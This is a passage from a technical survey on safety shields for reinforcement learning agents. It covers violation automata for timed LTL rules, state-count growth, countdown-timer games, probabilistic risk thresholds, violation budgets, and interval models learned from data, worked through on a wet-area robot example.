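To enforce or monitor a rule, a program needs the rule's *violation automaton*, a finite automaton that reaches a final state exactly when it has read one of the rule's bad prefixes. The wet-area rule compiles to an automaton with five states, but other rules that look just as simple need more than a thousand for a limit of 10.

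### Why a machine for finite traces is enough

The negation of a safe LTL formula is co-safe, so a trace that satisfies it does so after finitely many steps. For the drying rule, the negation is

◇(w ∧ (¬d U≤3 (c ∧ ¬d)))

which describes a wet agent reaching the charger too early. An automaton can recognise this event on a finite trace, so Reed and Lahijanian build theirs from the negated formula.

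Kupferman and Vardi used this fact to simplify model checking. Violating a general LTL formula may require an infinite run, so a model checker has to look for a path into a cycle that the system can repeat forever. For a safety formula, it only has to check whether some path reaches the automaton's final state.

An automaton is *tight* if it accepts every bad prefix, and *fine* if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating trace. A fine automaton may detect a violation some steps late, which matters for a monitor that should report violations at once. The delay doesn't change the probability of a violation, because every continuation of a bad prefix eventually reaches the final state.

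### Building the automaton by rewriting

The construction keeps a formula that states what the rest of the trace must satisfy. It starts with the rule itself. At each step it reads one set σ, works out what remains of the formula, simplifies the result and carries it forward. The rules for what remains are:

| Formula | Remainder after reading σ |
|---|---|
| p | true if σ contains p, otherwise false |
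| ¬p | false if σ contains p, otherwise true |
| φ ∧ ψ or φ ∨ ψ | the remainders of φ and ψ, joined in the same way |
| ○φ | φ |
| □φ | (remainder of φ) ∧ □φ |
| φ W≤k ψ, for k ≥ 1 | (remainder of ψ) ∨ ((remainder of φ) ∧ φ W≤k−1 ψ) |
| φ W≤0 ψ | (remainder of ψ) ∨ (remainder of φ) |

Bounded until follows the same pattern, except that φ U≤0 ψ leaves only the remainder of ψ. The last three rows are the earlier recursions written as instructions.

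Each distinct remainder becomes a state of the automaton, and the remainder "false" is the final state. The process ends because limits only count down, so the rules can produce only finitely many pieces. These pieces can combine in only finitely many ways, as long as the program removes repeated ones.

If the simplifier misses a contradiction, as with the earlier formula □(p ∨ (○q ∧ ○¬q)), the automaton is fine but not tight. One repair is to mark a state as final whenever all its successors are final, and to repeat this until nothing changes.

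### The wet-area automaton

Write wait(n) for ¬c W≤n d, and R for the drying rule □(w → wait(3)). Suppose the agent is in the water at step 0 and then stays away from every labelled area:

- Reading {w} turns R into wait(2) ∧ R.
- Reading ∅ turns this into wait(1) ∧ R.
- Reading ∅ again gives wait(0) ∧ R.
- Reading ∅ once more completes the wait and leaves R.

These four remainders and "false" are the only states. We call R *timer 0* and wait(n−1) ∧ R *timer n*, where the number is how many more steps the charger is off limits. The automaton starts at timer 0.

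The other half of the specification, □¬b, adds no states. It only sends every state to "violated" when the agent hits an obstacle or leaves the square. The complete table of transitions is:

| Set just read | From timer 0 | From timer 1 | From timer 2 | From timer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains b | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| contains d, without b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| contains w and c, without b or d | violated | violated | violated | violated |
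| contains c, without b, d or w | 0 | violated | violated | violated |
| contains w, without b, c or d | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| contains none of b, c, d and w | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

From "violated", every set leads back to "violated". The reward zone r has no effect on any transition.

On {w}, ∅, ∅, {c}, the automaton goes from timer 0 to 3, 2, 1 and then "violated". With one more empty set before the charge, it is back at timer 0 when it reads {c}, and it stays there. Both results match the earlier check by hand.

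The earlier variant, for an agent that may have left the water just before step 0, added ¬c W≤2 d, which is wait(2). Its starting formula is wait(2) ∧ R, so the automaton is the same but starts at timer 3.

### Why one timer is enough

Waits can overlap. After {w}, ∅, {w}, the rewriting rules give

wait(0) ∧ wait(2) ∧ R

with one wait from each visit to the water. But wait(2) implies wait(0): an agent that stays away from the charger for the next three steps, or until it has dried off, also does so for the next step. The older wait is redundant, and what remains is timer 3. In general, the newest wait outlasts all older ones, and a visit to the drying area ends them all together.

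The program has to check for this. A simplifier that removes only constants and exact duplicates keeps wait(0) ∧ wait(2) ∧ R as a separate state. It produces one state for each of the eight subsets of wait(0), wait(1) and wait(2), plus "violated". Standard minimisation, which merges states that allow the same continuations, then reduces these nine states to five. With a limit of 10, the program would build 1,025 states before minimisation reduced them to 12.

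A deadline also needs only one timer, but this timer tracks the oldest unanswered request, because that request has the least time left. A new request therefore doesn't restart the timer while an earlier one is pending.

### Counting states

The automaton for a waiting rule with limit k has k+2 states, one for each timer value from 0 to k and one for violation. No deterministic automaton (one whose next state depends only on its current state and the set it reads) can represent the rule with fewer. Letting i empty steps pass and then sending the agent to the charger distinguishes timer i from a larger timer j, because only the first timer has run out by then.

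When rules have separate triggers, the automaton must track every combination of their timer values, so each added rule multiplies the number of states. Suppose one rule imposes a wait of 10 steps after one event, and another imposes a wait of 20 steps after an unrelated event. The first timer has 11 values and the second has 21, and the two rules can share a violated state, so the automaton needs 11 × 21 + 1 = 232 states. Ten such rules with waits of 10 steps each need 11¹⁰ + 1 states, about 26 billion.

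The automaton needs far fewer states if the two rules share a trigger and neither wait can end early. The time since the last trigger then determines both waits, so one timer with 21 values tracks both, and 22 states are enough.

Among the simple rules, one that requires a response after an exact delay needs the most states. For □(r → ○ᵏg), the automaton must record whether there was a request at each of the last k steps, because each request needs its own grant exactly k steps later. If two histories differ at one step, only one of them has a request there. A continuation with a grant at every step except when that request's grant is due violates the rule after that history but not after the other. The automaton therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2ᵏ histories, plus one for violations, which makes 2ᵏ+1 states.

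| Rule | States | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait: □(w → (¬c W≤k d)) | k+2 | 5 | 12 | 22 |
| Deadline: □(r → ◇≤k g) | k+2 | 5 | 12 | 22 |
| Exact delay: □(r → ○ᵏg) | 2ᵏ+1 | 9 | 1,025 | 1,048,577 |
| Exact delay, no g before: □(r → (□≤k−1 ¬g ∧ ○ᵏg)) | k+2 | 5 | 12 | 22 |

The last row is FRET's interpretation of "after k−1 time units". It is stricter than the exact-delay rule, but its automaton is far smaller. If a second request arrives within k steps of the first, the first requires g to be true at a step where the second requires it to be false. The rule is then already broken, so the automaton never has to track more than one request. A designer who sees such a small automaton should check whether the rule was meant to forbid frequent requests.

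The exact-delay automaton is exponentially large because it is deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which request will go unanswered, count k steps from there and check that g is missing. It needs only k+2 states, and a model checker can use it because model checking only requires finding one violating path. Controlling an agent or computing the probability of a violation normally requires each finite trace to lead to a single automaton state, which rules out guessing.

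For arbitrary safety formulas in LTL, Kupferman and Vardi proved that the size of a tight automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, even if the automaton is nondeterministic. Their example amounts to the rule that after the first marker symbol in a stream, the next n bits must form a word that has not appeared before. The length of the formula grows only with n², but the automaton must track which of the 2ⁿ possible words have appeared. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets of words, or about 4.3 billion for five-bit words.

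A run-time monitor can avoid most of this. It follows only one trace, so it can store each timer as a number and ignore combinations of timer values that never occur. A program that builds a controller or a shield has to consider all the combinations, and the product model multiplies them by the states of the environment. A one-hour wait at ten steps a second needs 36,002 automaton states, and two independent waits of that length need about 1.3 billion.

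### Describing the automaton without listing its states

The first way around the problem is to describe states by bits. For the exact-delay rule with k = 10, ten bits record whether there was a request at each of the last ten steps. At each step, the first bit is set to true if there is a request and false otherwise, and each of the other nine takes the previous value of the bit before it. An eleventh bit records errors. It turns on when the tenth bit is true and g is absent, and then stays on. This takes eleven short equations instead of 1,025 states. With k = 1,000, it takes 1,001 equations, while the number of states has 302 digits.

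Cimatti and colleagues (2020) generate such descriptions automatically for their layered language, Extended Bounded Response LTL. The truth of a formula about the future depends on steps that a deterministic machine has not yet read, so they translate the bounded parts of a specification into formulas about the past, which have a definite truth value at every step. This translation is called *pastification*.

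It works because a bounded formula can look only a fixed number of steps ahead. This number, the *temporal depth*, is 0 for a proposition. Each "next" adds 1, and U[a,b] adds b to the larger depth of its two parts. For r → ◇≤k g, the depth is k. Once k steps have passed, the machine can look back and settle the matter:

○ᵏ□(Yᵏr → O≤k g)

Here Yᵏ means "k steps ago" and O≤k means "now or at one of the last k steps". The formula requires that, from step k onwards, if there was a request k steps ago, there was a grant at that step, at the present step, or at some step in between.

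The remaining steps are mostly routine. Rewriting rules remove nested "always" and "release" operators, each remaining one gets an error bit, and a binary counter tracks the initial run of "next" operators.

The past version of the rule detects violations late because it looks back three steps. If the wet-area agent is in the water at step 0 and at the charger at step 1, it has broken the rule by step 1, but the past version detects this only at step 3. This version yields a fine automaton, which is good enough for synthesis.

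Pastification avoids listing the states, but it still writes out the time limits. For a formula of length n with largest constant M, the size of the automaton's description is on the order of n³ · M^(log₂ n + 1), so it grows with M itself rather than with the number of digits in M. In their conclusion, Cimatti and colleagues list keeping the limits symbolic as future work.

Their complexity results reflect this. Deciding whether some controller can keep a specification takes at most doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME), or at most exponential time (EXPTIME) if the formula contains no numerical limits. Cimatti and colleagues' 2021 EXPTIME result, for the version with past operators, is presumably in terms of the formula's length after its limits are expanded, since their paper defines bounded until as shorthand for its expansion.

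### Countdown timers

Heim and Dimitrova also use rewriting but keep the limits as numbers. They observe that most of the states rewriting creates differ only in a number. Step-by-step expansion of ◇≤50 a, for example, produces 51 formulas, from ◇≤50 a down to ◇≤0 a. They replace all of these with a single *location*, a ∨ ◇[t]a, where t is a timer of duration 51 that drops by one at every step. If a occurs before the timer runs out, the obligation is met; otherwise, the rule is broken.

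In this style, a handwritten version of the drying rule can have three locations (no wait, waiting and violated) and one timer that restarts at every wet step. It still has three locations if the wait lasts an hour.

A rule needs several timers of the same duration when its obligations overlap and none makes another redundant. Heim and Dimitrova order these timers by when they will run out, so only the first can run out at any moment. When it does, the others move up and the expired timer can be reused. This ordering rules out many combinations that could never occur.

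The result is a *countdown-timer game*. At each step, the environment chooses the propositions it controls, then the system chooses its own. The system loses if the game reaches the violated location. A program solves the game by working backwards from the losing states. It repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the game into the set collected so far, until the set stops growing. The system can keep the rule if the initial state is not in the set.

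Working backwards can still take a number of rounds that grows with the time limit, because each round may add only one more timer value. Heim and Dimitrova therefore approximate by choosing a threshold and treating only the timer values close to zero or to the full duration exactly, since those determine when a timer runs out or has just restarted. All values in between count as one block. The program then solves the game twice. When only part of the block belongs to the losing set, one run adds the whole block and the other leaves it out.

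If the system wins even when the losing set is too large, or the environment wins even when it is too small, that player also wins the real game. If neither happens, the program doubles the threshold and tries again. It always finishes, because a threshold above half the longest duration makes the calculation exact.

In the paper's example, the system can choose between two moves, one of which leads to a loss when a timer of duration 1,000 runs out. An exact calculation needs 1,000 rounds to work through the locations on that route. With a threshold of 3, the program finishes in 7 rounds and finds that this move loses and the other wins.

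Heim and Dimitrova prove that solving countdown-timer games is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the game, with durations written in binary, so no method can solve every such game in polynomial time. Translating the formula can also produce a much larger game, so their method's worst case is triply exponential in the size of the formula. The method helps when few obligations overlap and most timer values behave alike.

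### How the tools performed

Cimatti and colleagues tested their tool, ebr-ltl-synth, on four families of formulas, each in 200 sizes, with a time limit of three minutes. They compared it with ltlsynt and Strix, which handle full LTL, and with Ssyft, which handles Safety LTL.

- The solving time of ltlsynt grew exponentially on both realizable and unrealizable formulas, and that of ebr-ltl-synth did not.
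- Strix also grew exponentially on the realizable formulas. On the unrealizable ones it was mostly about ten times slower than ebr-ltl-synth.
- Ssyft ran out of memory on most formulas, from size 7 in the realizable families. It uses a program that lists the automaton's states one by one.

These families consist of long chains of "next" and "always", without bounded operators, so they are weak evidence about large limits. One of them seems to contain a misprint. The paper describes it as realizable, but the formula requires an environment-controlled proposition to be true from some step on, which no controller can ensure. On 29 formulas from SYNTCOMP, a competition for synthesis tools, ebr-ltl-synth and Ssyft performed about equally well.

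Heim and Dimitrova tested large limits. They wrote 24 specifications for an office robot, with limits between 10 and 21,600 steps, and adapted 11 others from real-time control, such as a conveyor belt and railway crossings, with limits between 60 and 4,000. Each tool had 15 minutes per specification. Heim and Dimitrova's tool solved 22 of the 24 office specifications and 10 of the other 11. Strix solved 9 of the office specifications and none of the others, partly because it rejected some formulas as too long once the limits were written out. The tool by Cimatti and colleagues solved none of the office specifications, because it ran out of time on most and could not express the environment assumptions in the rest.

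A selection of the results follows. For the office robot, the number in brackets is the number of rooms it has to serve.

| Specification | Locations | Timers | Countdown-timer tool | Strix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (4) | 123 | 5 | 1.45 s | 97.3 s |
| Clean_C (1) | 10 | 4 | 0.05 s | 189 s |
| Clean_C (2) | 22 | 5 | 617 s | out of time |
| Clean_C (3) | 61 | 6 | out of time | out of time |
| Coffee (4) | 418 | 7 | 10.2 s | out of time |
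| Coffee_C (4) | 1,634 | 9 | 191 s | formula too long |
| Railway crossings (2,1,1) | 9,179 | 9 | 220 s | out of time |
| Railway crossings (1,1,1) | 3,111 | 7 | out of time | out of time |

The number of locations is a poor predictor of difficulty. Adding a second room made Clean_C more than ten thousand times slower, although the game still had only 22 locations, and one railway specification timed out while another with three times as many locations did not. Building the game took less than two minutes in every case, so the long running times come from solving it. On the benchmarks that Cimatti and colleagues used, where limits matter less, the two tools were about equally fast.

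### Tools from 2025 and 2026

*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) covers safety properties, co-safety properties and any combination of the two with "and", "or" and "not". One specification can then require that the robot never charge while wet and that it eventually reach the goal. The paper's four algorithms all represent states symbolically, but their worst case is still doubly exponential. The paper widens the range of properties but does not improve how large time limits are handled.

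*SemML* (2025) adds machine learning to automata-based synthesis for full LTL, but a plain LTL specification still has to spell out every time limit.

Large time values are also a problem outside synthesis. *Implementing Metric Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2026) translates timed rules into a logic program with a Boolean variable for each pair of a trace position and a possible clock time. A trace of 100 positions with times up to 3,600 needs about 360,000 such variables. The paper reports that long traces make the program much larger, and finer time units make it larger still.

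For a specification with several long limits, countdown timers are therefore still the most direct of these methods. A designer can also reduce the number of states by using longer time steps. With one step per second instead of ten, the two independent one-hour waits need about 13 million states instead of 1.3 billion, but more can happen unobserved between steps.

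## Restricting a controller to actions that keep the rule

The violation automaton can detect violations, but a shield also needs a model of the environment to prevent them. We assume for now that the engineers have a model with exact probabilities.

### The product model

Take a reduced wet-area world with four places: the water, a slippery ledge, the drying area and the charger.

| Place | Action | Next place |
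|---|---|---|
| water or ledge | wait | ledge with probability 0.98, charger with 0.02 |
| water or ledge | dry | drying area with probability 0.97, charger with 0.03 |
| ledge or drying area | charge | charger |
| charger | collect | water |
| charger | stay | charger |

The product model combines this world with the five-state automaton for the drying rule, whose timer shows for how many more steps the charger is off limits. A program builds it in five steps:

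1. Pair every place with every automaton state, which gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs.
2. Let the automaton read the label of the starting place. An agent that starts at the charger begins in (charger, timer 0).
3. For each pair and action, go through the possible next places. The automaton reads the label of the next place and changes state, and the resulting pair gets the probability of that place.
4. Mark every pair that contains "violated" as bad.
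5. Merge the bad pairs and drop those that the agent can never reach. Seven states remain: (charger, 0), (water, 3), (ledge, 2), (ledge, 1), (ledge, 0), (drying area, 0) and the bad state.

In symbols, with δ for the automaton's transition table, step 3 is

P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The agent breaks the timing rule exactly when it reaches the bad state, so enforcing the rule now only requires keeping the agent out of that state.

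Published definitions differ in when the automaton reads a label. In Reed and Lahijanian's product, it reads the label of the state the agent is leaving, so it registers a violation one step late. This delay doesn't change the probability of a violation. In the 2026 paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, it reads the label of the next state, as here, but the printed definition skips step 2 and, read literally, would treat an agent that starts in the water as dry.

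The product also shows why a policy needs more than the location to choose an action. In (ledge, 1), "charge" breaks the rule, while in (ledge, 0) it is harmless and useful. A deterministic policy whose only input is "ledge" must do the same thing in both cases, so it either breaks the rule or never charges from there. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the learner accepts the shield's state as an extra input. A small program can track the timer from the labels seen so far and pass it to the network.

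### Allowing no risk at all

Alshiekh and colleagues build their shield by treating the product as a *safety game* between two players. The system picks the actions, and the environment picks any outcome that is possible in the model. The game does not use probabilities, so a slip with probability 0.02 counts as much as one with probability 0.9. The system wins if the game never reaches a bad state.

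As with the countdown-timer games, a program works backwards from the bad states. It repeatedly removes states in which every available action could lead to a bad or already removed state, and stops when there are no more to remove. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the system can keep the rule forever. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region.

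The game for the hot-water tank has 602 states, most of them winning. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because once the valve closes it must stay closed for three seconds, and up to 3 litres can flow out in that time.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won, and the guarantee no longer applies.

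In the slippery world, this strictness makes the task impossible. In (water, 3), (ledge, 2) and (ledge, 1), every available action can end at the charger, so the program removes all three states in the first round. The shield then blocks "collect", and the agent never gets any reward.

### Before or after the choice

A shield can act before or after the controller picks an action. A *preemptive* shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions to pick from. A *post-posed* shield lets the controller pick freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn either kind into the other. For instance, the choices that a post-posed shield would leave unchanged form the list for a preemptive one.

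A preemptive shield needs a controller that can accept a changing list of allowed actions. A post-posed shield also works with a trained network that has no input for the timer, because the shield tracks the timer itself. To make the shield interfere less, Alshiekh and colleagues let the controller submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

If training continues behind a post-posed shield, the designer has to choose whether to penalize an action that the shield replaces or give it the reward that the substitute earned. The second option gives the learner no reason to stop proposing that action. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

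Checking every action can be slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured a shield on five trained navigation policies. It changed between 5% and 11% of the actions and prevented all collisions, but running the controller took 31 to 40 times as long. To reduce the delay, they prove in advance that the network is safe in certain regions of its input and switch the shield off there. Their shield handles continuous inputs, but for a finite product, a program can compute the risks beforehand. Heck and colleagues' version of the all-or-nothing shield answered over 2,000 queries a second, including simulation time.

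### Allowing a small risk

Now suppose the agent may break the rule with a probability of at most 0.05. We consider a single trip, so the risk ends once the agent is dry.

After the water, the agent has three forbidden steps left. Waiting them out fails with probability 1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588, so the shield should block waiting. The action "dry" fails with probability 0.03, which is acceptable. Waiting is also acceptable for an agent on the ledge with two forbidden steps left, because it fails with probability 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396.

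A shield, however, has to judge one action at a time, and the risk of a single "wait" depends on what the controller does next:

| Forbidden steps left | Wait, then act as safely as possible | Wait until the end | Wait, then take the riskiest remaining option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0494 | 0.0588 | 0.0684 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0396 | 0.0494 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

(The last column leaves out "charge", which any shield would block while the timer runs.)

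*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses the optimistic score in the first column. All three entries in that column are below 0.05, so a shield with that threshold allows "wait" every time. A controller that waits three times therefore fails with probability 0.0588, although each decision passed the check. This happens because the check counts only future risk. Once the agent is on the ledge, it has survived the first chance of a slip, and the shield no longer counts that chance. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a check of this type and acknowledges that it ignores past risk.

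Reed and Lahijanian use the pessimistic score in the last column. Their algorithm starts with every action allowed and computes the highest violation probability that any remaining policy could cause from each state. It removes actions whose probability reaches the threshold, then repeats the calculation with the rest until there are no more to remove. In the slip case, it blocks the first "wait", at 0.0684, and leaves only "dry". With two steps left, it allows "wait", at 0.0494, though this now matters only for runs that start on the ledge.

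This shield caps the total risk, but it also blocks a policy that waits once and then dries off. That policy fails with probability 0.0494, so it meets the requirement. A shield that blocked the second "wait" instead of the first would be equally safe and would allow this policy. The slip case is a counterexample to Reed and Lahijanian's claim that their algorithm keeps the maximal set of safe policies.

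Sometimes no action meets a fixed threshold. In that case, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) falls back on the safest action, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action within a set margin of the safest. Both leave the agent at least one action to take, but neither restores the guarantee. A relative threshold, which might allow actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, never blocks every action. But it doesn't cap the total risk either, and when the safest action has no risk, it blocks every action that has any.

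### Risk over many cycles

A useful agent makes more than one trip. If it uses "dry" on each trip, the probability of at least one violation in n cycles is 1 − 0.97ⁿ:

| Cycles | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |

On average, the first violation comes in the 33rd cycle. The optimistic check would still approve every trip, because each trip has a risk of only 0.03 and can be followed by staying at the charger forever.

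The drying rule begins with an unbounded "always", so it covers every cycle the agent makes. The three-step limit inside the rule doesn't limit the number of cycles, because each trip starts a new wait. If every cycle carries a fixed 0.03 risk of breaking the rule, the probability of keeping it forever is zero. An agent that cycles forever can keep the rule with probability 0.95 only if the risk per cycle shrinks fast enough for the total to stay small. In a finite model, a non-zero risk can't shrink below some fixed value, so the agent must eventually either dry off with no risk or stop going into the water.

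Reed and Lahijanian assume that random disturbances have a maximum size, because if disturbances could be arbitrarily large, one would eventually push the agent out of any bounded area.

The alternative is to limit the guarantee. To get through 100 cycles with probability 0.95, the agent can take a risk of at most about 0.0005 per cycle, and "dry" carries nearly sixty times that risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* also limits its guarantee to a fixed number of steps ahead. But a horizon that moves with the agent gives a much weaker guarantee than a fixed mission length. With a horizon of one cycle, the agent always has a 97% chance of getting through the next cycle, but it will probably break the rule within 100.

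### Violation budgets

Ideally, a shield would cap the total risk and never interfere with a policy that is already safe enough. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield of the usual kind can do both for a risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the probability of death may be at most 0.5. An acceptable policy can then take the fatal action in one room but not in both. The shield has to decide in the room the agent has entered, without information about what the policy would have done in the other. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, the agent is certain to die under some policies, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

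Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by making the controller commit itself in advance. Each state carries a number, which they call a safety level and the 2026 paper calls a *violation budget*. It is the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there. Along with each action, the controller assigns a budget to every possible next state, under two conditions:

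- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may get less than the lowest violation probability achievable from it. The bad state therefore always gets 1.

In the two-room example, the controller can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, but it has to do so before it knows where it will land.

The two conditions cap the total risk because the expected budget never rises. If the budget starts at 0.05 and every violation uses up 1, the probability of a violation can't exceed 0.05, however long the run lasts.

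In the slip case, the agent leaves the water with a budget of 0.05. If it waits, the possible slip uses 0.02, which leaves at most (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.0306 for the ledge. "Dry" needs 0.03 there, so it is still within the budget. A second "wait" would leave (0.0306 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.0108 for the last forbidden step, where even the safest action needs 0.02, so the shield blocks it. The controller can therefore dry off immediately or after one "wait". The optimistic check would also have allowed the second "wait", and the pessimistic check would have blocked the first.

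The budget applies to the average over the controller's random choices, so a controller may wait all three steps with probability 0.69 and dry off at once otherwise. Its average is then 0.69 × 0.0588 + 0.31 × 0.03, just under the budget of 0.05. A designer who wants every possible plan to stay below 0.05 has to rule out such mixtures separately.

The budget runs out quickly over repeated cycles. After one trip with "dry", (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.97 = 0.0206 remains, and the next trip needs at least 0.03. The shield blocks that trip unless the controller randomizes whether to take it. To allow more trips, the designers must accept a higher threshold or build a less slippery ledge.

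Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall tested the method on several grid worlds, a streaming buffer and the game Pacman, with episodes of 40 to 1,000 steps. The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training. In Pacman, the model had over 100,000 states even with the coins left out because they don't affect safety. The budget enlarges the state and action spaces, and the shielded agents usually learned a little more slowly than unshielded ones. They learned much more slowly in a world where the direct route was too dangerous and they had to find a way around lava.

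The robust version by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues doesn't assume exact probabilities. It applies the budget condition to the worst case within a set of possible probabilities, and it builds the violation automaton into the shield. Suppose the engineers know only that "wait" slips with probability between 0.01 and 0.03. In the worst case, the first "wait" then leaves a budget of (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.97 = 0.0206. No action on the ledge fits within that budget, so the agent has to dry off at once. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield meets the threshold for all probabilities in the set. Under further conditions, including exact values for the lowest achievable risks, the agent can also earn as much reward under the shield as the best safe policy does.

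Heck and colleagues cap the total in another way. They build a shield from logged decisions and allow another decision only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the threshold. In one test, an agent that managed a device's power and ignored safety failed with probability 0.479. A step-by-step threshold shield left that figure unchanged for limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, while the shield built from logs reduced it to 0.010, 0.050 and 0.097 respectively. The shield built from logs allowed 79% to 91% of the agent's choices, compared with 77% for the all-or-nothing shield.

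### Rules that change during a run

Each of these shields enforces one fixed rule. But a robot in unknown surroundings discovers obstacles as it moves, and each obstacle adds a region to avoid. Computing a new shield each time may take too long, and covering every combination of n possible rules in advance would require 2ⁿ shields.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) prepares one all-or-nothing shield per basic rule. When several rules apply, the program first keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. This can create dead ends, because if one rule allows only "left" in some state and another allows only "right", no action remains. The program therefore also removes every action that could lead to that state, and repeats this until there are no dead ends. In the paper's tests, the preparation took minutes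 and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield.

The robot can also receive a new rule too late, when it is already in a state from which it can't keep the rule. To prevent this, the shield treats everything beyond the range of the robot's sensors as unsafe. The robot keeps its current shield until the program finds a new one that covers the robot's position.

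The method covers only rules of the form "always stay in this set of states". A timed rule takes that form in its product model, but the basic shields must share one set of states, so the product would need a timer for every rule that might apply. When a time limit changes, it must also be clear whether the new limit applies to events before the change. Suppose the drying time changes from three steps to ten while the agent is at the charger, five steps after leaving the water. If the new limit applies to that earlier visit to the water, the agent has already broken the rule, and no shield can prevent the violation.

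With probability thresholds, even switching between two safe shields can be unsafe. In the two-room example, one safe shield allows the fatal action only in the first room, and another allows it only in the second. If the program picks a shield after the agent lands in a room, and picks the one that allows the fatal action there, the agent's probability of dying can reach 1. Heck and colleagues prove that updating their shields during a run can cause this problem, so they update them only between runs.

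*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case, in which the rule stays the same and knowledge of the environment improves. In one example, a train must always stop before a given point, but the shield starts with only cautious bounds on how well the brakes work. As measurements tighten those bounds, the shield lets the train accelerate in more situations.

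## Guarantees when the environment must be learned from data

Most of the shields described so far need a model with exact probabilities, but engineers often have only a record of the actions an agent took and the states they led to. A model fitted to such data is never exact. One remedy is to give each transition an interval that should contain its true probability, and to require the controller to keep the rule even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. A Markov decision process with such intervals is an *interval model*. A *robust model* is more general because it allows any set of possible probabilities.

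### Learning a single step

Reed and Lahijanian build an interval model for agents that move in a continuous space, such as the wet-area agent. They assume the next state is f(x, a) + v, where x is the current state, a is one of finitely many actions, f is an unknown function and v is a random disturbance of known maximum size. The data are independent samples, each with a state, an action and the next state.

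They learn f with *Gaussian process regression*, which predicts the output at a new point as a weighted sum of measured outputs. A function called the kernel measures how similar two points are and so determines the weights. The method also returns a variance, which is small near the data and grows with distance from them. *Deep kernel learning* passes the points through a neural network before comparing them, which makes the predictions more accurate and keeps a formula for the error:

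ε(x, δ) = σ(x) √(B² − γ) + √((λ/2) ln(2/δ))

For each coordinate, the prediction at x is off by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here σ(x) is the standard deviation, B limits how irregular f can be, γ accounts for what the data already explain, and λ depends on the noise and on where the data lie.

The formula requires that the kernel can represent f and that B is a valid limit. Engineers must assume both, because no finite data set can rule out a sharp spike between two measurements. The formula also treats the kernel as fixed in advance. In the two-dimensional experiments, Reed and Lahijanian train the network on all 1,000 samples for each action and then predict from 100 points. If the 100 points come from those samples, their noise has already influenced the kernel, which the formula doesn't strictly allow for.

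### From cells to probability intervals

To reason about whole runs, Reed and Lahijanian divide the state space into finitely many cells and treat each cell as one state. The cell edges follow the edges of the labelled regions, so all points in a cell have the same label. One extra cell stands for everything outside the state space.

For each cell and action, a program works out where the learned function sends the whole cell, then allows for noise and prediction error. Take a one-dimensional example in which the function maps a cell to the range from 0.53 to 0.58. The noise lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and is negative half the time, and the prediction error is at most 0.015 with probability 0.99. If the noise is negative, the agent lands between 0.505 and 0.595 even with the largest such error, so it is certainly in the cell from 0.5 to 0.6. If the noise is positive, it may land just beyond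 0.6. This gives the following intervals:

| Next cell | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 |
| any other | 0 | 0.01 |

The 0.01 in the last row is the chance that the error bound is wrong, in which case the agent could be anywhere. Smaller cells or a finer division of the noise would narrow the other two intervals.

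### Removing actions

The program then combines the cells with the violation automaton, as it would with exact probabilities, and keeps the intervals. To find the worst-case risk of an action, it gives every next state its lowest probability, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state.

Suppose an action can lead to a quiet cell with risk 0.01, to a riskier cell with risk 0.04, or straight to a violation. The probability intervals for these outcomes are 0.6 to 0.9, 0.1 to 0.4, and 0 to 0.03, respectively. In the worst case, the violation has probability 0.03, the riskier cell 0.37 and the quiet cell 0.6, so the action's risk is 0.03 + 0.37 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0508. With a threshold of p = 0.05, the program removes the action. If more data lowered the upper bound on the violation's probability from 0.03 to 0.02, the worst-case risk would be 0.0412 and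 the action could stay.

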